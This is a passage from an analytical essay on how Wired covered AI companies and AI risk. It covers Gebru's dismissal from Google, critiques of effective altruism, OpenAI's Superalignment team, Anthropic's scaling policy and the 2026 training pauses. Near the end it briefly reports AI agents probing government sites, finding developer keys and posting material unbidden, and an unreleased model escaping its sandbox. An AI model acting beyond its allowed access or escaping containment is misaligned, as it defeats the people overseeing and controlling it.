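Dean's complaint about content may have been fair, but it doesn't explain what happened. Authors normally fix missing citations by adding them, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Gebru had offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the work and made future reviews more open. Otherwise she would leave, once she had made sure her team could cope. Kacholia refused and ended her employment at once, citing Gebru's email to the women's list as unfit for a manager. "Ousted" is a reasonable word because, although Gebru had offered to leave, Google chose the date and added its own reason.

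Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. One Google employee told him that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising, the oldest and most powerful parts of the company. Other people suspected a turf war with other ethics teams. Gebru had also clashed with managers over the treatment of women and Black employees, and one researcher called her behaviour "very far outside the norm". The dispute is therefore not conclusive evidence that Google suppressed the paper to protect a product.

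Later events further support that suspicion. Another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and deleting references to Google's own technology. Google then told its researchers that work on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. It also dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of taking confidential documents. She had been using a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. The published paper, as cited in the blog post *Stochastic parrots*, lists four authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and omits the three other members of the Google team who had worked on it.

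Joy had wanted scientists to police themselves and to report dangers even if they suffered greatly for it. Gebru's experience suggests that an employer can penalize a researcher heavily even for a survey of published work. Simonite pointed out that independent experts distrust pollution research funded by chemical companies, whereas much of the research on AI's harms came from AI companies. Few universities could match those companies' money, data or computing power. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher whom Gebru had encouraged to stay in the field, told Simonite that "true accountability needs to come from the outside".

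### Two essays against effective altruism

Gebru turned her criticism from one company to a whole movement in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), an opinion piece for Wired. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to find ways of doing the most good, and the movement's donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk. Effective altruism was in the news because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by one of the movement's largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, had just gone bankrupt.

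Gebru wrote that many effective altruists thought the world's most urgent problem was stopping an AGI from exterminating humanity. They also thought AGI was probably inevitable, so they wanted to make it beneficial, and she argued that this gave AI labs a noble reason to build it. Her main example was OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others founded in 2015 with a promise of $1 billion. Five years later it released GPT-3, which by her account set off a race to build ever larger models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives had founded as a safety company, raised $704 million in 2021, mostly from donors she linked to effective altruism.

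She argued that this race was already harming people. Meta had withdrawn the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because researchers got it to write papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass. OpenAI had dropped a limit on sharing realistic AI-generated faces after newer companies called such measures "paternalistic". As an alternative, she praised Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive te reo Māori under a licence that ensured Māori benefited first from their data.

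Her examples of harm are better supported than her account of its cause. Thiel and Musk had each spoken at a conference of effective altruists, but that is weak evidence that the movement's ideas drove their investment. Simonite's reporting also points to a commercial cause. Google was promoting BERT as an improvement to its search engine in October 2019, months before GPT-3's release, and its researchers went on to build more powerful successors. Google had ample reason to do this without any theory about human extinction. Gebru's argument works better for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose stated purpose was to make advanced AI safe by building it.

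An effective altruist who reposted the piece on the movement's forum called it misinformation but didn't address its arguments. A more useful comment under the repost came from someone who thought Gebru was wrong to say that investors' interests had captured safety research, but said that people could act on her concerns either way. Those concerns included carbon emissions, propaganda, the exploitation of workers who prepare data, and the concentration of power. The commenter added that working on these problems would be the best way for effective altruists to prove her wrong.

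On this view, work on present harms and work on extinction need not compete. The argument is good where both need the same safeguards. A company that can suppress a paper about biased training text can also suppress one about a model that helps to make weapons, so independent review and protection for dissenting employees would help with both. The argument is weaker on money and attention. "Research priorities follow the funding", Gebru wrote, and a grant spent on one kind of work can't be spent on the other. The commenter would not have missed public language models at all if companies had kept them as laboratory experiments. That policy might have satisfied Gebru and Joy, but it would have left the companies with little to sell.

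*The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (Wenar, 2024), by the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar, is mainly about foreign aid rather than AI. Wired published the essay as a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Wenar's main target was GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how many lives they save per dollar. He accused it of advertising the benefits and leaving out known harms. People had used insecticide-treated bed nets for fishing, which threatened food supplies, and a bandit in Nigeria had killed two people while looking for a vaccination charity's money.

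He connects his argument to AI risk through expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Someone using this method picks the option with the highest total. Bankman-Fried had said he would play a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying all human life, and would keep playing, double or nothing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so playing again always has the higher expected value. But the chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 0.12 percent.

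Wenar thought that longtermism, which gives future generations the same moral worth as living people, led to similar recklessness. If hundreds of billions of future lives are at stake, almost any sacrifice of present lives can seem justified. He also complained that nobody could check the forecasts. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at just under 17 percent, and a century without one wouldn't prove him wrong.

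This is a good reason to distrust the 17 percent, but an unreliable estimate could just as easily be too low as too high. The double-or-nothing game is also a poor argument against people who fear superintelligence, because many of them accuse AI labs of playing it. Wenar himself listed AI safety, along with poverty relief and pandemic preparation, as work that young people were right to want to do.

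GiveWell's reply appears in a forum discussion, *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024). GiveWell said that its research did account for possible harms, that most of Wenar's information was on its own website, and that parts of his essay were misleading. Another participant noted that many side effects missing from GiveWell's figures were good. In *Leif Wenar's Criticisms of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew agreed that evaluators should be more open about harms but was more sceptical of the claim that the whole approach was flawed because donors do not answer to the people they affect. In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) counted Wenar's essay among "two mighty takedowns" of the movement but called Pettigrew's criticism "rather sensible".

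The most damaging objection came from the philosopher Richard Chappell, in a comment on Wenar's *Open Letter to Young EAs*. He wrote that Wenar had urged readers to picture the harm that action might do but not the likelier harm of doing nothing. If the essay persuaded people to stop giving, more children would probably die of malaria. The same objection applies to AI. Wenar wanted decision-makers to look into the eyes of the people they might hurt, but that test favours people who are present and easy to identify over the victims of a disaster that nobody prepared for.

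### What Katie Drummond changed

Gebru and Wenar were outside contributors, so their essays don't show what Wired's editors thought. Chris Anderson replaced Katrina Heron, who had published Joy's essay, as editor in 2001. Scott Dadich, Nick Thompson and Gideon Lichfield followed, and Katie Drummond took over in 2023. Simonite's cover story and Gebru's essay appeared before Drummond became editor, so the magazine's suspicion of technology companies did not begin with her.

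Drummond made politics a regular part of Wired's coverage. In an interview recorded in July 2025 for The New Yorker Radio Hour's *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump's America*, she called the technology industry "the locus of power in the United States". She set up a politics team before the 2024 election and had it work with business reporters who knew the industry. When Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began cutting federal agencies in 2025, civil servants sent Wired many tips, and people close to Musk explained what Silicon Valley was thinking.

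*How Drummond has remade Wired* (Roush, 2026) quotes a New York Times profile by Katie Robertson, which describes how Wired identified the young engineers who held key roles in DOGE and revealed that DOGE staff had direct access to the Treasury's payment systems. Wired's reporters found that a few technologists had gained control over the machinery of government, a danger that depended on neither superintelligence nor biased software.

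Drummond drew a broader conclusion in an interview with Darcy (2025), *WIRED for the Moment*. She called the older Wired a chronicler, "and too often a champion", of an industry that liked to appear above politics. She now saw the defining story as America's "authoritarian turn", with the technology industry as an accomplice. The DOGE reporting is strong evidence that people from the industry gained unusual power over government. Calling that authoritarianism is a political judgment, which she made openly as the magazine's editor.

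She told The New Yorker Radio Hour that much of the talk of AI catastrophe, though not all, "was marketing", because companies raising billions of dollars want their products to sound powerful. Her example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had warned of widespread fraud by AI impersonators while also overseeing a business that scans people's irises to verify their identity.

In 2000 Joy, by contrast, saw no profit for companies in publicising the dangers of what they made. Drummond's point is compatible with Gebru's experience, since a company can gain from talk of enormous future power and still lose from a paper about faults in its current product. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false. Joy had no AI model to sell when he issued his, and Drummond herself advised listeners to ask whether a speaker ran an AI company or was an independent researcher.

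Readers can ask the same question about Wired's motives. Drummond told Darcy that hard-hitting journalism was good business, because a language model can summarise lifestyle articles but can't replace original reporting, and readers will pay for what they can't get elsewhere. Yet in Magazeum's 2024 interview *Champion of a Better Future*, she said that technology companies were Wired's biggest category of advertiser. Those advertisers probably won't reward attacks on their industry, even if subscribers do.

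### Whether Wired has given up its optimism

According to Robertson's March 2026 profile, Drummond constantly hears from people who think Wired has strayed too far from its techno-optimism. Musk, the subject of much of its reporting, has called it a "far-left wing propaganda mouthpiece". Drummond responded in the profile that anyone who still didn't understand why Wired covered politics was "either willfully ignorant or a complete idiot". She was defending the choice of subject, which a reader could accept and still think the magazine had become too gloomy about technology.

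She had given a fuller answer in November 2024, just after Donald Trump's re-election. *What Wired is planning for its coverage* (Roush, 2024) quotes her statement that technological progress and scientific discovery will "improve human lives", though "often turbulently, too often inequitably". She wrote that Wired would always choose to believe that the world's best days were still to come. She told Magazeum that Wired's job in every era had been to "champion a better future", but that covering technology now with the founders' uncompromising optimism would be "journalistically unsound". She thought the founders had wanted a place for ideas and fine writing, while she wanted original reporting that held people to account.

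Officially, Wired still holds that technology improves life. Drummond has dropped the magazine's early hostility to regulation. Her statements aren't enough to judge how hopeful the articles themselves are, since there are thousands of them by many writers.

Ethan Mollick tried to answer part of that question in November 2026, when he used an AI model to compare Wired's treatment of AI with its treatment of the early internet. He found that the magazine covers the two differently, and Kelly agreed. It is unclear which articles the model read, how it judged them, or whether anyone checked its readings by hand. The finding is therefore tentative, though it fits Karpf's account of the 1990s magazine.

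Even a careful comparison of this kind could not easily isolate AI as the cause. Wired was a young magazine of ideas when it covered the early internet, but it covers AI as an established newsroom, after two decades in which social media disappointed many of its admirers. Drummond told The New Yorker Radio Hour that in 2008 and 2009 all technology journalism was as optimistic as Wired. If the rest of the press has also become more pessimistic since then, the change is weak evidence about Wired in particular, and comparing its AI coverage with that of other current publications would be a better test.

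Kelly's agreement carries some weight because he helped edit the early issues, but he also has a stake in their outlook. According to WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025), Mollick thinks public discussion dwells too much on possible catastrophes and too little on making AI work for people. Drummond shares some of his impatience with talk of catastrophe, but she has assigned her reporters to cover who controls the technology.

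## What Wired's reporting on AI companies found

Joy hoped that the people who build dangerous technologies would restrain themselves. Wired's reporting on OpenAI and Anthropic is useful evidence on whether they will, because the founders of both companies said advanced AI could be catastrophic and gave this as a reason to build it themselves. If these companies can't restrain themselves, there is little reason to expect restraint from companies that never promised it.

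### OpenAI and openness

Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would share most of its research. *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free* (Metz, 2016), a Wired profile, cited people involved who said larger companies had delayed the announcement by trying to outbid OpenAI for staff. Wojciech Zaremba, a former intern at Google and Facebook, said he received offers of two or three times his market value. He called the sums "borderline crazy" and thought they were at least as much an effort to prevent OpenAI's creation as to hire him. He joined OpenAI for less money. Joy had hoped that scientists would make such sacrifices, but Zaremba made his for the free exchange of knowledge, which Joy wanted to limit.

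OpenAI's founders considered openness a safeguard. When Steven Levy interviewed them at the launch, he asked whether giving AI away would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered, as quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), that well-meaning people far outnumber the others and can together restrain them. This argument is reasonable where defenders can at least keep up with attackers. Joy worried about cases where they can't, because one person might release something that multiplies. Altman admitted to Levy that if Dr. Evil built something nobody could counteract, "then we're in a really bad place".

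In Metz's profile, Nick Bostrom objected that if OpenAI published everything, bad actors could take its research before anyone had made it safe. If it held some work back, he wondered how it would differ from Google or Facebook. He still thought such a laboratory could reduce the chance that one company would monopolise superintelligence.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. Tom Simonite covered the decision for Wired in "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of internet text and was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

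Levy later learned more from OpenAI's staff. Alec Radford, the researcher behind the GPT models, had worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce spam. Mira Murati, by then chief technology officer, said the company had consulted misinformation experts and argued internally about how much to release. OpenAI eventually published the full model. Levy saw no great harm from it, but noted that this didn't guarantee more powerful models would be harmless too.

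The GPT-2 decision showed restraint, but only in what OpenAI published. The company went on to build GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. OpenAI had also begun to need revenue, and models are harder to sell if they are given away. Because keeping models private was now good for business as well as cautious, it was no longer good evidence of caution by itself.

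### What Levy learned inside the company

Levy's "What OpenAI Really Wants" was the cover story of Wired's October 2023 issue. He travelled around London with Altman, interviewed the company's leaders and investors, and drew on conversations with them going back to 2015. He attributes OpenAI's change mostly to its need for money. Early in 2018, Musk proposed taking control of OpenAI, and when the others refused, he left and stopped funding it. OpenAI had no revenue, and each new model needed far more computing power than the one before.

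People at OpenAI who thought AI would be safest in the hands of a non-profit found that a non-profit couldn't pay to develop it. In March 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit arm under the control of its non-profit board. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion and received an exclusive licence to commercialise the technology. Joy had feared that commercial competition would drive dangerous research.

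OpenAI tried to keep some limits. It warned investors that they might lose everything, and its documents said that all financial arrangements would be reconsidered if it created AGI. The board would decide when that had happened. When Levy asked Altman, who sat on the board, how it would decide, Altman said that it might use several tests but that he preferred to keep those conversations private, so outsiders can't check this limit.

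Levy also reported an internal debate over whether to release ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman was in favour because he wanted the public to get used to a weaker system before GPT-4, which was nearly finished and undergoing safety work. He told Levy that it made no sense to "build AGI in secret and drop it on the world". This is a serious argument against secrecy, because people can't prepare for a technology they have never seen.

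But the release also gave competitors a reason to hurry. Microsoft put the technology into its Bing search engine the following February, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know we made them dance". Levy concluded that this started an arms race in which companies were tempted to release products before fully vetting them.

"In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT" (March 2023) reported on an open letter asking AI labs, including OpenAI, to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Altman did not sign it. "Runaway AI Is an Extinction Risk, Experts Warn" (May 2023) covered a one-sentence statement that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed that statement, which did not require him to do anything.

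### The 20 percent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Will Knight's May 2024 Wired article, "OpenAI's Long-Term AI Risk Team Has Disbanded", reported that OpenAI had confirmed to the magazine that the team no longer existed. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and other groups were to take over the work.

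Fortune published more damaging evidence four days later, since a company can close a team without abandoning its subject. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. The team published one paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had stopped its more ambitious work.

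One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never said how to count the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. OpenAI could therefore have argued that most of the commitment was still to come, but it dissolved the team in the first year and didn't respond to Fortune's questions. Even on the generous reading, the promise covered a fixed amount of computing, so the team's share would have shrunk as the company bought more chips.

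Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the shortage was there from the start or got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company needed to keep stepping up its safety work to match each new model, but they did not say that the team had received its 20 percent.

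The sources feared losing their jobs or their shares. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a research paper. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that allowed it to take back vested equity, which could be worth a large sum, if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known of the provision, OpenAI had never used it, and he was "genuinely embarrassed".

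### Anthropic's case for competing

Levy profiled Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, in a 2025 cover story, "If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born". He again relied on interviews with the founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had left OpenAI. They argued that powerful AI was coming whether or not they built it, and that a leading company could study the most capable models, show that safe ones sell, and so push its competitors to adopt the same precautions, a strategy Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

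The argument depends on rivals copying the precautions and on the leader stopping if its own models became too dangerous. There is some evidence for the first condition. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was meant to meet the second condition. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was conditional relinquishment. Joy had never said which research should end or when, so in that respect Anthropic's pledge was more practical than his essay.

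Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the company preferred to respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review, and separately lists the company's recommendations for the whole industry.

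Anthropic's reasoning resembles Virginia Postrel's objection to Joy in 2000, that others would develop the technology whatever Americans decided. It may be correct, since a pause by the most careful company could put a less careful one in the lead. But it also undermines the race to the top, because a company that won't stop while its rivals continue lets them set its pace. Gebru had complained that a safety mission gave AI labs a noble reason to build what they feared, and the new policy makes that complaint harder to answer.

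### The pauses and secrets of 2026

Seven months later OpenAI did pause on its own. Its November 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause in training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. An Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), dates the decision to September 25, hours after the company had disclosed other incidents. Over the summer its agents had found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being told to. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI began the pause before announcing it.

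OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Condon counted this as the company's second halt in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME, had reported on an earlier halt, when OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

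These pauses came closer to relinquishment than any other event of 2026. OpenAI, a leading developer, stopped work on its most valuable product while its competitors carried on, and no law required it to. This is some evidence that one company can slow down alone. However, lawmakers and experts were pressing the labs to slow down, and President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI could expect public pressure but little government compulsion.

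The September pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI gave up no line of research. Freeman Dyson raised a closer precedent in his reply to Joy. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some DNA experiments until they had rules for doing them safely. A long pause is much harder for OpenAI to sustain because it acted alone, while the biologists acted together.

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that they had told the US government, that they planned to move their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027, and that there was no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies would not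 publish their methods, and Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they were restricting access to the research.

This was the kind of knowledge Joy worried about, since anyone who has the method could use it without rare materials. But the companies had gone looking for it, to find weaknesses early and give defenders time to act, and Joy's proposal doesn't adequately address that reason. The weaknesses already existed, and, according to the statement, American labs are not the only ones doing research. Withholding a discovery therefore resembles what OpenAI did with GPT-2, not relinquishment, though the case for secrecy is stronger here because the harm is more specific and there is no obvious product to protect.

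It is also unclear how voluntary the secrecy was. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. In the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) likened the role of the National Security Agency (NSA) to "a secret regulatory regime". Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, adds from the same report that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If these accounts are right, the episode is better evidence of what a government can obtain from a few large companies than of what they would do unprompted.

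That possibility weakens an assumption Joy shared with his critics, that the new technologies would need no large facilities. Postrel concluded from Joy's claim that enforcement would require inspectors in every garage. The most capable AI models do need large facilities, so officials can start with a handful of companies. This works only while few others can build such models, and it gives a security agency a great deal of unpublicised power.

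### How far the reporting can be trusted

Levy's profiles depended on access, and he acknowledged what he missed without it. A little over a year after OpenAI's founding, he interviewed Brockman over breakfast and walked him back to the office, where Brockman kept him in the vestibule and fetched him a T-shirt. Levy wrote that if he had gone in and asked around, he might have learned how badly the research was going. By 2023 he could talk to almost everyone, but they were mostly executives with a company to defend. They assured him that the non-profit board would keep the pursuit of profit in check. Two months later the board fired Altman, the staff rebelled, and Altman returned while several directors who had removed him left. The profile is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed, or wanted readers to believe, but weaker evidence of what they would do under pressure.

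In March 2023 Wired also published rules limiting its own use of AI. They barred stories containing text that AI had written or edited, unless the use of AI was the point of the story and the magazine disclosed it. Staff could still try AI tools for headline suggestions, story ideas and research. The rules reduce the risk of invented facts but can't remove it. In 2025 Wired retracted a freelancer's feature after concluding that AI had probably produced it, and explained the failure in "How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer".

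The magazine's investigation of Perplexity, an AI search company, relied much less on anyone's word. In "Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine" (June 2024), Dhruv Mehrotra and Tim Marchman used server records to show that a machine apparently run by Perplexity was visiting pages on Condé Nast's sites that the publisher had asked such machines to avoid. They also made a web page containing a single sentence and asked Perplexity's chatbot to summarise it. The chatbot produced a story about a girl following glowing mushrooms through a forest, and the records showed no attempt to open the page. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said the reporters misunderstood how his company and the internet worked.

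The robots.txt file that Perplexity apparently ignored is a request with no technical enforcement, so it works only if companies choose to respect it. The investigation adds evidence about whether AI companies restrain themselves, although it concerns copying web pages rather than catastrophic risks. Wired had a stake in the result because its own articles were among those at issue, but other people could repeat the tests.

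A licensing deal between OpenAI and Wired's owner, Condé Nast, raises a different conflict of interest. In August 2024 Condé Nast agreed to let OpenAI display material from Wired and its other magazines in ChatGPT, for an undisclosed sum. All four of Wired's reports on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024 appeared before the deal, so the money can't have influenced them, but they also can't show whether Wired has been as willing to criticise OpenAI since.
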